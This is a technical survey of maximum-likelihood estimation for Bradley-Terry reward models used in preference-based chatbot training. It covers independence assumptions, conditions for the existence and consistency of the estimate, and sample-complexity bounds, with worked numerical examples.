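# Maximum-likelihood estimation of Bradley-Terry reward models: consistency, sample complexity and the independence assumptions behind them

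## The Bradley-Terry model and the three draws behind each label

The Bradley-Terry model for pairwise comparisons gives each item a number, and the probability that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their numbers. Statisticians have applied it to chess players, sports teams, wines and academic journals. Developers of language models use it to turn people's choices between chatbot responses into a *reward model*, a function that scores responses, and they use the scores to train the chatbot further. The usual way to fit the numbers is maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the recorded choices most probable. Statisticians have proved many results about how close the fitted values come to the true ones after a given number of comparisons. Nearly all of the proofs assume that the comparisons are independent, but the kind of independence differs from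 one theorem to the next.

### One comparison

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why the sky is blue, and the chatbot produces two responses. Response $a$ explains the scattering of light in four accurate sentences. Response $b$ is longer and digresses into reflections from the ocean. An annotator reads both and prefers $a$. This adds one row to the dataset, containing the prompt $x$, the two responses, and a *label* recording which one the annotator preferred.

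Under the Bradley-Terry model there is a reward function $r$ such that

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)}+e^{r(x,b)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If the rewards are 1.79 for $a$ and 0.69 for $b$, their exponentials are 6 and 2, and $a$ wins three times in four. An annotator who picks $b$ has not contradicted the model, since one label in four should go that way. (Whether the randomness sits inside each annotator or between annotators who want different things is a separate matter, and a troublesome one.)

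The Plackett-Luce model extends this to rankings. The annotator picks the best response with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, then the best of those left, and so on down. For a ranking $a_1 \succ \dots \succ a_K$ of $K$ responses,

$$P(a_1 \succ \dots \succ a_K \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(x,a_j)}}{\sum_{k=j}^{K} e^{r(x,a_k)}}.$$

If we add a third response $c$ with reward 0, the exponentials are 6, 2 and 1, and the ranking $a \succ b \succ c$ has probability $\tfrac{6}{9}\times\tfrac{2}{3}=\tfrac{4}{9}$. With only two responses, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

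Louis Thurstone proposed a model of comparative judgement in 1927 in which Gaussian noise perturbs each item's value. Ernst Zermelo, working on chess tournaments, arrived at the rule above soon afterwards, in a paper that most authors date to 1929. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts how Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952. In 1959 Duncan Luce derived the rule for choice sets of any size from the axiom that the odds of choosing $a$ over $b$ do not change when other options are added or removed. Replacing the Gaussian noise in Thurstone's model with independent noise from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, gives exactly Plackett-Luce. Hamilton and colleagues note that Thurstone's model and Bradley-Terry usually give very similar fits in practice, so the choice of the logistic curve makes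 little difference.

### The likelihood and the loss

Take $n$ comparisons. In the $i$-th, the prompt is $x_i$, the responses are $a_i$ and $b_i$, and the label $y_i$ is 1 if the annotator preferred $a_i$ and 0 otherwise. Write $\Delta_i(r) = r(x_i,a_i)-r(x_i,b_i)$ for the reward difference. The log-likelihood is

$$\ell(r) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[\, y_i \log \sigma(\Delta_i(r)) + (1-y_i)\log \sigma(-\Delta_i(r)) \Big],$$

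and the maximum-likelihood estimate (MLE) is the $r$ that makes it largest. Change the sign, write $a_i^+$ for the preferred response and $a_i^-$ for the other, and the result is the logistic loss that reward-model training minimizes:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,a_i^+)-r(x_i,a_i^-)\big).$$

In the example, the loss is $-\log 0.75 \approx 0.29$ when the label favors $a$ and $-\log 0.25 \approx 1.39$ when it favors $b$. Training a reward model is therefore logistic regression on reward differences, as described in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026).

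With a single pair one can do the fit by hand. If 75 of 100 annotators prefer $a$, the estimated difference is $\log(75/25)\approx 1.10$, with a standard error of about 0.23. Four times as many labels would halve that. (If all 100 prefer $a$, the likelihood keeps rising as the difference grows, and no finite estimate exists.)

The form of $r$ varies between applications. The classical theory estimates one free parameter for each of $N$ items, such as chess players. This is impractical for chatbot responses. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) points out that annotators compare only a limited number of prompt-response pairs, and those sparsely. The reward therefore has to be a function of features that responses share. The simplest choice is linear, $r_\theta(x,a)=\theta^\top\phi(x,a)$, where $\phi(x,a)$ is a list of $d$ features. *Principled Reinforcement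 Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses this case and takes $\phi$ to be the output of a pre-trained language model without its last layer.

### What comparisons leave open

Adding 5 to every reward leaves every difference unchanged, and therefore every probability, so no number of labels can distinguish the two reward functions. For a fixed list of items, the usual remedy is a convention, such as requiring the rewards to sum to zero.

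The ambiguity is larger with prompts because annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt. One can add 5 to the rewards of all responses about the sky and subtract 40 from those of all responses about tax law without changing anything observable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent when they differ by a function of the prompt alone. Equivalent rewards induce the same preference probabilities under Plackett-Luce. They also lead to the same optimal chatbot in the reinforcement learning that usually follows, because that step also weighs responses to the same prompt against each other. The ambiguity therefore does no harm in training, but it does when people compare rewards across prompts. Comparisons within prompts can't justify reading a reward of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another as evidence that the first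 answer is better, or setting one cut-off score for all prompts.

The same thing happens among items whenever the comparisons split them into unconnected groups. If annotators compared $a$ with $b$ and $c$ with $d$, but never compared an item from one pair with an item from the other, each pair has its own free constant. Shared features can connect the groups. In the linear model, all prompts share a single $\theta$, so labels about tax law inform rewards about the sky. Even then, the comparisons can't identify some directions of $\theta$. A feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its length, cancels from every difference, so its coefficient can be anything. *ResponseRank* (2025) adapts the classical condition to say that reward differences are meaningful only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect.

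### Prompt, responses, label

Behind each row of the dataset stand three random draws. In the notation used so far, with $r^*$ for the true reward,

$$x_i \sim \rho, \qquad (a_i,b_i)\sim q(\cdot \mid x_i), \qquad y_i \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(r^*(x_i,a_i)-r^*(x_i,b_i))\big).$$

Zhu and colleagues set up the problem this way, as do most later analyses. "Independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.) means something different for each draw.

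Prompts are independent if knowing the prompts already in the dataset doesn't help predict the next one, and identically distributed if they all come from the same distribution $\rho$. Successive turns of one conversation are not independent. Prompts collected from schoolchildren in January and from programmers in June are not identically distributed.

For the responses, independence means that once the prompt is fixed, the pair does not depend on any other row. Identical distribution means that one mechanism $q$ produces all the pairs, so retraining the chatbot halfway through collection violates this assumption by changing $q$. Independence *within* a pair is a separate assumption. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, assume that both responses are independent samples from one policy (a chatbot regarded as a distribution over responses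 to each prompt). Zhu and colleagues allow any joint distribution, so $b$ might be a deliberately damaged copy of $a$. The choice of $q$ also determines what a reward model can learn from the labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the model may learn about format and refusals but nothing about subtle truthfulness.

Given the prompts and pairs, labels are independent if knowing one does not help predict another. They are not identically distributed, because the preference probability varies from pair to pair, but it is always $\sigma$ of the reward difference. Independence fails when one annotator who prefers long answers labels hundreds of rows, or when an engineer splits one ranking of four responses into six pairs and treats them as six separate judgements.

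### Independent given the pairs, or independent outright

Two assumptions are now available, and one is much weaker than the other. The weaker is that the labels are independent given all the prompts and pairs:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid \text{all } x_i,a_i,b_i) = \prod_{i=1}^n P(y_i \mid x_i,a_i,b_i).$$

The stronger assumption is that whole rows $(x_i,a_i,b_i,y_i)$ are i.i.d. It implies the weaker one, but the converse is false. Suppose the first response wins with probability 0.9 in half of all pairs and with probability 0.1 in the other half. If two annotators separately label the same randomly drawn pair, their labels are independent given the pair. Without conditioning on the pair, the labels are dependent, because they agree with probability $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$, whereas independent labels with the same overall frequencies would agree half the time.

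The log-likelihood above needs only the weaker assumption. Under the stronger one, the probability of the full dataset has extra factors $\rho(x_i)$ and $q(a_i,b_i\mid x_i)$. These do not depend on $r$, so they drop out of the maximization, and we can compute the estimate without knowing $\rho$ or $q$. But $\rho$ and $q$ do matter for how well the estimate will perform on unlabelled prompts.

Even the weaker assumption, that labels are independent given the comparisons, restricts how the pairs are chosen. In a knockout tournament, the line-up of the final reveals who won the semi-finals, so given the full list of matches, the earlier results are no longer random. The same problem arises when earlier labels influence which pairs are compared later. In their survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) observe that the assumption implicitly requires the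 choice of comparisons to be independent of the items' true utilities.

In a *fixed design*, the analysis treats the compared pairs as given and only the labels as random. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) uses this setting and requires choosing the pairs, and the number of times to compare each, before collecting any labels. In a *random design*, the pairs are also drawn from a distribution, and the theorem holds on average or with high probability over those draws. For a list of items, the most common random design includes each possible pair in the comparison graph (the network that links items annotators have compared) independently and with the same probability. For reward models, the random design is the draw from $\rho$ and $q$.

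Readers can't tell from a paper's description of its data whether its theorem treats the prompts and responses as random or fixed. Zhu and colleagues describe them as random, but state their basic error bound conditionally on the pairs that annotators saw. The bound therefore covers, for example, ten thousand labels on twenty prompts, which a theorem that assumes i.i.d. rows would not. However, it measures error only along the feature differences in those pairs.

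### Independence and a correct model are separate premises

A dataset can satisfy every independence assumption and still not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose annotators prefer $a$ to $b$ with probability 0.7, $b$ to $c$ with probability 0.7, and $c$ to $a$ with probability 0.7. In any Bradley-Terry model the odds around a cycle multiply to 1, but here they multiply to $(7/3)^3\approx 12.7$, so no reward function fits. With equal numbers of comparisons on each pair, the MLE converges to equal rewards for all three items and so predicts 50% for every pair. More independent labels do not correct this. Fang and colleagues explain that the model generally has too few parameters, because $N$ items have $N(N-1)/2$ free preference probabilities and the model has only $N-1$ free parameters. Ten responses, for example, have 45 preference probabilities, which the model must fit with 9 parameters.

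Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, separate the two premises by assuming i.i.d. rows but nothing about rewards. They show that minimizing the logistic loss then gives the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the true ones in Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the gap between two distributions), averaged over pairs in proportion to how often annotators compare them. How often each pair is compared therefore changes the answer when the model is wrong, but only the precision when the model is correct and the comparisons connect the items. If the comparison of $c$ with $a$ is dropped from the cyclic example, the model fits the remaining two pairs perfectly but predicts that $a$ beats $c$ about 84% of the time, when the true rate is 30%.

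Independence can fail even when the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. If a contractor enters each of 1,000 labels ten times, each row on its own still has the correct probability, and the MLE doesn't change. But the 10,000 rows contain only as much information as the original 1,000 labels, so a standard error computed from the row count is too small by a factor of about 3.2.

Pukdee and colleagues define "positive–negative conditional independence" to mean that, given the prompt, the winning and losing responses are independent draws from two distributions $p_+$ and $p_-$. This condition applies within a single row and does not restrict dependence between rows. It guarantees that a Bradley-Terry model with reward $\log(p_+/p_-)$ fits, and a developer can satisfy it by using one generator for good responses and another for bad ones. The sampling scheme of Viano and colleagues does not in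 general satisfy it, because the two responses are drawn independently but sorting them into winner and loser makes them dependent.

### Terms for judging an estimate

An estimator is *consistent* if it converges to the true value as the amount of data grows without limit. The true value is defined only if the model is correct and a convention fixes the free constants. The data can grow by adding labels on the same $N$ items or by adding items as well.

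Consistency does not determine how quickly the error shrinks as comparisons are added. The *sample complexity* is the number of comparisons sufficient, or necessary, to bring the error below a stated level with a stated probability. In the single-pair example, where $a$ wins 75% of the time, estimating the reward difference with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 530 independent labels. If $a$ wins 99% of the time, it takes about 10,000, because nearly every label is the same and the information comes from the rare exceptions. Almost every theorem in the field therefore assumes a bound $B$ on the size of the rewards or of the parameter.

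The *minimax rate* is the smallest worst-case error that any estimator can achieve over a class of problems, as a function of quantities such as $n$ and $N$. It measures how hard the problem is, so the MLE or any other estimator can be judged against it. The definition of the class must include the bound $B$ on the rewards, because the minimax error is infinite if rewards can be arbitrarily large, as Shah and colleagues show.

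## When the maximum-likelihood estimate exists and converges

A maximum-likelihood estimate can fail to exist even when the model is correct and every label is independent. Suppose annotators compare each pair of three responses to one prompt, $a$, $b$ and $c$, ten times. The labels on $b$ and $c$ split five to five, and $a$ wins all twenty of its comparisons. By symmetry, $b$ and $c$ get the same reward. If the reward of $a$ is higher by $t$, the probability that it wins all twenty is $\sigma(t)^{20}$, which is 0.38 at $t=3$, 0.87 at $t=5$ and 0.999 at $t=10$. This probability keeps rising with $t$, so no finite $t$ maximizes it, as with a single pair on which all annotators agree. A program fitting the model will therefore return a large value of $t$ that depends on when it stopped.

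### Ford's condition

Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and Lester Ford in 1957 worked out exactly when a unique finite maximum-likelihood estimate exists. As Bong and Rinaldo (2021) state the condition in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, the estimate exists if and only if, for every split of the items into two non-empty groups, some item in the first group has beaten some item in the second. Because either group can be taken as the first, each needs a win over the other. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from every item to every other.

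In the example, the condition fails for the split between $a$ and the other two because $a$ never loses. If $a$ had lost once to $b$, the estimate would be finite and would put $a$ about 2.9 above the average of $b$ and $c$. The condition also fails when a group is unbeaten. If $a$ and $b$ trade wins but neither ever loses to $c$, both of their estimates diverge to infinity, while the gap between them stays finite.

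Ford's condition is stricter than connectedness of the comparison graph. An eight-player knockout tournament connects all its players in seven matches, but the estimate never exists because the champion is unbeaten. Connectedness identifies the rewards up to a single constant, and one can check it before collecting any labels. Ford's condition also depends on the labels, so even a good design satisfies it only with some probability.

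The linear reward model has a similar condition. Suppose some direction $v$ in feature space scores the preferred response at least as high as the other in every row, and strictly higher in at least one. Moving $\theta$ further along $v$ then always raises the likelihood, so no finite estimate exists. Such a direction always exists when the feature differences in the $n$ rows are linearly independent, which can happen only if $d \ge n$.

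### Repairs and what they cost

One fix is to maximize the likelihood only over rewards between $-B$ and $B$. A maximum then always exists, but in the example it lies on the boundary, where $a$ gets $B$ and the other two get $-B/2$ each. The estimated lead of $1.5B$ therefore depends on the analyst's choice of $B$. Bong and Rinaldo object that analysts rarely know a suitable value.

A ridge penalty subtracts $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \theta_i^2$ from the log-likelihood, where $\theta_i$ is the reward of item $i$. It has the same drawback in a milder form. The penalized estimate puts $a$ ahead by 2.4 with $\lambda=1$ and by 4.2 with $\lambda=0.1$. Fang and colleagues point out that this penalty is equivalent to a Gaussian prior on the rewards, and that another common prior is equivalent to adding fictitious comparisons to the data. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the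 strong connection condition fails* (2014) uses a related method, slightly perturbing the win counts. If the perturbation shrinks like $\sqrt{\log N/N}$ as the number of items $N$ grows, the estimate stays consistent, provided every two items share a large enough fraction of their opponents and the range of rewards does not grow too fast.

The crudest fix is to delete every competitor that never won or never lost. In *Asymptotic theory of sparse Bradley–Terry model*, Han, Ye and colleagues (2020) did this with men's professional tennis matches from 2017 and fitted the model to the remaining 203 players. In a ranking of chatbots, the same rule could remove the best one if it had never lost.

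### A fixed list of items

Now let $N$ stay fixed while $n$ grows. Suppose the comparison graph is connected and each compared pair receives a fixed share $w_{ij}$ of the comparisons. Every true probability $p_{ij}=\sigma(\theta_i^*-\theta_j^*)$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, so each item in a compared pair eventually beats the other at least once. Ford's condition therefore holds with probability tending to 1.

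Consistency then follows from the law of large numbers and strict concavity. By the law of large numbers, the fraction $\hat p_{ij}$ of comparisons that $i$ wins against $j$ converges to $p_{ij}$. The average log-likelihood

$$\frac{\ell(\theta)}{n}=\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\Big[\hat p_{ij}\log\sigma(\theta_i-\theta_j)+(1-\hat p_{ij})\log\sigma(\theta_j-\theta_i)\Big]$$

converges at each $\theta$ to the same expression with $p_{ij}$ in place of $\hat p_{ij}$. Each term of the limit peaks where $\sigma(\theta_i-\theta_j)=p_{ij}$, and the true rewards achieve this for all pairs at once.

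If the graph is connected, the log-likelihood curves downward in every direction except that of adding a constant to all rewards, and the sum-to-zero convention removes that direction. The limit is therefore strictly concave and has no maximum other than $\theta^*$, so it is lower on any small sphere around $\theta^*$ than at the center. For large $n$ the same is true of the average log-likelihood, because concave functions that converge at each point converge uniformly on the sphere. A concave function that is lower on a sphere than at the center has its maximum inside, so the estimate lies inside the sphere. Since the sphere can be as small as we like, the estimate converges to $\theta^*$.

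The size of the error depends on the score. For item $i$, the score $s_i$ is the number of comparisons the item won minus the number the true rewards would lead one to expect. Expanding the likelihood equations to first order gives

$$\hat\theta-\theta^*\approx \mathcal I^{+}s,\qquad \mathcal I=\sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})\,(e_i-e_j)(e_i-e_j)^\top.$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between $i$ and $j$, and $e_i$ is the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The Fisher information matrix $\mathcal I$ is the Laplacian of the comparison graph with a weight of $p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$ on each comparison. This weight is $1/4$ for an even match and close to zero for a lopsided one. The matrix $\mathcal I^{+}$ is the inverse of $\mathcal I$ on vectors that sum to zero.

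By the central limit theorem, $s$ is approximately normal. If the labels are independent, their variances add and the covariance of $s$ is exactly $\mathcal I$. The covariance of the error is then $\mathcal I^{+}\mathcal I\,\mathcal I^{+}=\mathcal I^{+}$, the inverse Fisher information. Statistical software computes standard errors from this matrix. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) credits a 1960 paper by Otto Dykstra with proving consistency and asymptotic normality when the number of comparisons of every pair grows without limit.

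### Two items

With two items, a true difference $\Delta$ and $k$ wins for the first in $n$ comparisons, the estimate and its approximate variance are

$$\hat\Delta=\log\frac{k}{n-k},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat\Delta)\approx\frac{1}{n\,p(1-p)},\qquad p=\sigma(\Delta).$$

The variance formula follows from the variance of the win rate, $p(1-p)/n$, multiplied by the square of the slope of the log-odds, $1/(p(1-p))$.

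With 100 labels, the standard error of the estimated $\Delta$ is about 0.23 when $\Delta=1$, where the first item wins 73% of the time, and about 0.75 when $\Delta=4$, where it wins 98.2% of the time.

The normal approximation is also poor at $\Delta=4$, so the standard error of 0.75 understates how hard it is to measure a difference this large. The expected number of losses in 100 labels is below two, so the estimate is usually one of a few values: 4.60 after one loss, 3.89 after two and 3.48 after three. With probability 0.16 there are no losses and no finite estimate exists. At $\Delta=1$ the chance of this is negligible.

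### Lists that grow

In many applications new items keep arriving along with new labels. The argument for fixed $N$ then breaks down because the number of parameters grows with the data. Statisticians know from the Neyman–Scott problem that maximum likelihood can be inconsistent in such cases, when each new parameter brings only a fixed amount of data with it. (Giving every annotator a separate parameter can cause the same trouble.)

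Simons and Yao (1999), in *Asymptotics when the number of parameters tends to infinity*, proved that the Bradley-Terry estimate avoids this problem when every pair of items is compared a fixed number of times. Each item then has $N-1$ opponents, so the number of labels per parameter grows with the number of items. The estimate is *uniformly* consistent, meaning that the largest error over all items goes to zero. This is stronger than convergence of the average error, which would allow the estimates for a few items to remain badly wrong.

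Simons and Yao also proved asymptotic normality, by approximating the inverse of the information matrix with a much simpler matrix. Under this approximation, the variance of $\hat\theta_i-\hat\theta_j$ is $1/v_i+1/v_j$, where $v_i=\sum_k n_{ik}p_{ik}(1-p_{ik})$. This is the variance from estimating each item's reward separately with all its opponents' rewards known. With 1,000 equally good items and one comparison per pair, the standard error of a difference is about 0.09.

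Their theorems limit the range of rewards through $M=\exp(\max_i\theta_i^*-\min_i\theta_i^*)$, the odds that the best item beats the worst. For asymptotic normality, $M$ must grow more slowly than $N^{1/10}/(\log N)^{1/5}$, which allows hardly any growth, since $N^{1/10}$ is only about 4 when $N$ is a million. The theorems also require every pair to be compared, which takes at least 499,500 comparisons for 1,000 items. *Sparse paired comparisons in the Bradley-Terry model* (Yan, Yang and Xu, 2012) allows some pairs to go uncompared, but its conditions still require a total number of comparisons on the order of $N^2$.

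Han, Ye and colleagues let the probability $p$ that a given pair meets shrink as $N$ grows. Ford's condition holds with probability tending to 1 if $M\log N/(Np)\to 0$. With $M$ bounded, uniform consistency holds for $p$ as small as $(\log N)^3/N$. No theorem could go far below $\log N/N$, because a random graph that sparse is disconnected. Earlier proofs relied on common opponents, but two items in a sparse graph may have none. The 2020 proof expands one set of items from the item with the most overestimated reward and another from the item with the most underestimated reward, adding opponents with similar errors at each step. Once both sets contain more than half the items, they must overlap, so the two extreme errors are close to each other.

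Their simulations show how far these limits are from practical sample sizes. With 1,000 equally good items and $p=\log N/N$, each item has about seven comparisons, and Ford's condition failed in every run. An item with seven even matches has a 1 in 64 chance of winning or losing them all, so among 1,000 items some almost certainly will. At $p=(\log N)^3/N$, or about 330 comparisons per item, the estimate existed, but the worst relative error in $e^{\theta_i}$ still averaged 0.48. With 15,000 items it was 0.32. The estimate is less likely to exist when rewards span a wide range. For 500 items with about 23 comparisons each, Ford's condition failed in 1% of runs when $M=1$ and in 56% when $M=\sqrt{500}$.

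For asymptotic normality, the 2020 theorem needs far denser data, with $p$ above the order of $(\log N)^{1/5}/N^{1/10}$. This requirement turned out to be a limitation of the proof. In the simulations, nominal 95% confidence intervals covered the true value 94% to 95% of the time with 2,000 items and only about 123 comparisons per item. Fang and colleagues describe later theorems that allow sparser data. Statisticians lowered the requirement for uniform consistency to a constant times $\log N/N$ by removing one item at a time and measuring how little the other estimates move. They used a similar argument that removes two items to prove normality at $p$ of order $1/N$ times a power of $\log N$.

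### Uneven graphs and wide score ranges

Real comparison graphs are rarely uniform, since popular items are compared more often than obscure ones. Bong and Rinaldo allow any fixed graph and put no separate bound on the rewards. They show that if $\lambda_2(\mathcal I)$, the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Fisher information, is at least $2\log N$, Ford's condition for existence fails with probability at most $2/\sqrt N$. When every pair is compared equally often, this allows $M$ to grow almost as fast as $N/\log N$, whereas Simons and Yao had assumed growth slower than $\sqrt{N/\log N}$.

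Bong and Rinaldo's consistency theorem needs a somewhat larger eigenvalue. The proof is difficult because the log-likelihood flattens out when reward differences are large, so an estimate far from the truth may have only slightly lower likelihood. They therefore measure each error $x$ by $\sqrt{|x|+1}-1$, which grows like $|x|$ for small errors but only like $\sqrt{|x|}$ for large ones. The resulting bound depends on the reward gaps between items that annotators compared, whereas Shah and colleagues used the gap between the best and worst items.

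This matters when most comparisons are between near equals. Suppose the rewards spread out like draws from a normal distribution, so that their range grows like $\sqrt{\log N}$. Bong and Rinaldo calculate that the older bound guarantees consistency only if each compared pair meets more than about $e^{8\sqrt{\log N}}\log N$ times. Their own bound requires slightly more than $(\log N)^{5/2}$ meetings, if items meet only opponents within about $N/\sqrt{\log N}$ places of them in the ranking. For 1,000 items, ignoring constants, the older bound requires billions of meetings per pair and the newer one a little over a hundred. But to arrange such matches, a designer must already know roughly how the items rank. A system that learns this from earlier results violates the assumption that the pairs are fixed in advance.

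The newest theorem, in a preprint of October 2026, covers uneven graphs but goes back to assuming a bounded range of rewards. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, treat each comparison as a one-ohm resistor joining two items. The *effective resistance* $R_{ij}$ is the resistance an ohmmeter would show between $i$ and $j$. Ten direct comparisons and no other route give 0.1 ohm, a chain of three single comparisons gives 3, and twenty shared opponents, each compared once with both items, give 0.1 again. Let $L$ be the graph Laplacian, here without division by $n$, and $\lambda_2(L)$ its smallest non-zero eigenvalue. If $\lambda_2(L)$ grows faster than $(\log N)^2$, then with probability at least $1-N^{-2}$ every pair satisfies, up to a constant factor,

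$$\big|(\hat\theta_i-\hat\theta_j)-(\theta_i^*-\theta_j^*)\big|\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{R_{ij}\log N}+\frac{(\log N)^2}{\lambda_2(L)}.$$

The first term is essentially the standard error for that pair, enlarged by $\sqrt{\log N}$ so that the bound holds for all pairs simultaneously. The second comes from the curvature that the first-order expansion omits, and depends on the weakest connection in the graph. If each pair is compared independently with its own probability, uniform consistency requires only that $N$ times the smallest of these probabilities grow faster than $(\log N)^2$. Earlier theorems often limited how unequal the items' numbers of comparisons could be, so extra data on popular items could put a dataset outside their scope. The new theorem avoids this problem because adding comparisons never raises $R_{ij}$ or lowers $\lambda_2(L)$. Asymptotic normality still requires the first term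 to dominate the second, which can fail for two items far better connected than the rest of the graph.

### What dependence between labels breaks

For a fixed list, the consistency proof uses the independence of labels only to apply the law of large numbers, which also holds under weak dependence. Suppose each annotator contributes at most $m$ labels, and labels from different annotators are independent. Each label then has a non-zero covariance with at most $m-1$ others, so the variance of the win rate on a pair is at most $m/(4n_{ij})$. This still goes to zero as $n_{ij}$ grows, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The marginal probability of each label must still be the one given by the Bradley-Terry model.

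The central limit theorem also has versions for weakly dependent data, so the error remains approximately normal. However, the covariance of the score is now a matrix $V$ different from $\mathcal I$, so the inverse Fisher information no longer gives the right standard errors. The covariance of the error becomes $\mathcal I^{+}V\mathcal I^{+}$, which analysts can estimate from each annotator's total score.

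The law of large numbers can also fail when all the labels depend on a shared factor. Suppose a company flips a fair coin to choose between two sets of guidelines for its annotators. Annotators prefer $a$ to $b$ with probability 0.9 under one set and 0.5 under the other. Before the coin flip, every label has probability 0.7 of favoring $a$. But as labels accumulate under the chosen guidelines, the win rate of $a$ converges to 0.9 or 0.5, not to 0.7.

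The proof of existence relies more heavily on independence when the list of items grows. To show that Ford's condition holds, Bong and Rinaldo bound the probability that one group of items never loses to the other, then add these probabilities over all $2^{N-1}-1$ ways to split the list into two groups. The sum is small only because each probability is exponentially small in the information crossing the split. This exponential bound comes from Bernstein's inequality, which applies to sums of independent terms. Bounds that use only the variance shrink too slowly to offset the number of splits. If the dependence stays within independent clusters of at most $m$ labels, Bernstein's inequality still applies to the cluster totals, but the argument then needs about $m$ times as much information.

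Dependence between labels also makes an infinite estimate more likely at ordinary sample sizes. In the two-item example with $\Delta=4$, the probability that no finite estimate exists is 0.16 with 100 independent labels. It rises to 0.83 if the 100 rows are ten independent judgements entered ten times each.

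## How many comparisons a fixed set of items needs

A consistent estimate can still be badly wrong after 20,000 comparisons, so planning a labelling budget requires error bounds that hold for a given number of comparisons $n$. Shah and colleagues proved such bounds for pairs fixed in advance. They assume $N$ items on a connected comparison graph, independent labels, and true rewards that sum to zero and lie between $-B$ and $B$. Their estimator maximizes the likelihood over rewards in that range.

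### Error on compared pairs and error on rewards

Suppose the $i$-th comparison is between items $a_i$ and $b_i$. The graph Laplacian, this time with a division by $n$, is

$$L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (e_{a_i}-e_{b_i})(e_{a_i}-e_{b_i})^\top .$$

For an estimation error $v=\hat\theta-\theta^*$, the data-weighted error is

$$v^\top L\,v=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (v_{a_i}-v_{b_i})^2,$$

which is the average squared error in the reward differences of the pairs that annotators compared. The squared Euclidean error $\|v\|^2=\sum_j v_j^2$ instead gives every item the same weight, however weakly the comparisons connect it to the rest.

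Leaving out constants that depend on $B$, the minimax rates are

$$\mathbb E\big[v^\top L\,v\big]\asymp\frac{N}{n},\qquad\qquad \frac{N^2}{n}\;\lesssim\;\mathbb E\|v\|^2\;\lesssim\;\frac{N}{\lambda_2(L)\,n}.$$

The lower bounds hold for every estimator once $n$ is large enough. The maximum-likelihood estimate achieves the upper bounds, and the same argument works for linear reward models. The Euclidean upper bound follows from the data-weighted one because $v^\top Lv\ge\lambda_2(L)\|v\|^2$. Another lower bound depends on the small eigenvalues of $L$ and exceeds $N^2/n$ when the graph is poorly connected.

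The data-weighted rate is the same for every connected graph. When all items are equally good, the covariance of the estimate is approximately $4L^\dagger/n$, where $L^\dagger$ is the inverse of $L$ on vectors that sum to zero, so the expected data-weighted error is $4(N-1)/n$. With 100 items and 20,000 comparisons, the typical error in the reward difference of a compared pair is 0.14. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, every difference has this typical error. If they compare only neighbors in a line, the errors add up along the line, giving a typical error of 1.4 in the difference between the first and last items.

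Shah and colleagues describe their bounds as sharp, which is true for fixed $B$, but the gap between the upper and lower bounds widens quickly as $B$ grows. In their high-probability bound for the maximum-likelihood estimate, the model-dependent factor in front of $N/n$ is about 500 at $B=1$ and about 640,000 at $B=2$, where the best item beats the worst 98% of the time. The corresponding lower-bound factor falls from 0.42 to 0.07. Some of this gap arises because the proof covers many models besides Bradley-Terry. With the logistic curve, the residual of a single label never exceeds 1 in absolute value, and using this reduces the two upper factors to about 90 and 3,200.

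### Why the rewards need a bound

Suppose two items are compared ten times and the first wins every time. An estimator must return some number for the first item's lead in score, say 5. If the true lead is 1,000, this dataset is almost certain to occur, and the squared error is about 990,000. A larger estimate doesn't limit the worst-case error, because the true lead could be larger still.

The proof for $N$ items uses the same idea. With probability at least $2^{-n}$, the item with the higher reward wins every comparison. No estimator can distinguish $\theta^*$ from $10\,\theta^*$ or $1{,}000\,\theta^*$ given such data. The error in this case has no upper bound, and its probability is positive, so the worst-case expected error is infinite for every $n$.

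### The lower bound, step by step

Shah and colleagues prove that no estimator beats these rates by reducing estimation to identification. They construct $M$ reward vectors, any two of which are at least a distance $s$ apart, and suppose that one of them generated the labels. If an estimator's error were always below $s/2$, the true vector would be the one nearest to the estimate, so the estimate would identify it. No such estimator exists if the labels don't contain enough information to identify the vector.

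Fano's inequality makes this precise. Let $\beta$ be the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the label distributions of two vectors on the list. Any attempt at identification fails with probability at least $1-(\beta+\log 2)/\log M$, so the worst-case squared error is at least of order

$$s^2\Big(1-\frac{\beta+\log 2}{\log M}\Big).$$

The proof therefore needs a long list of vectors that are far apart as rewards but produce similar labels.

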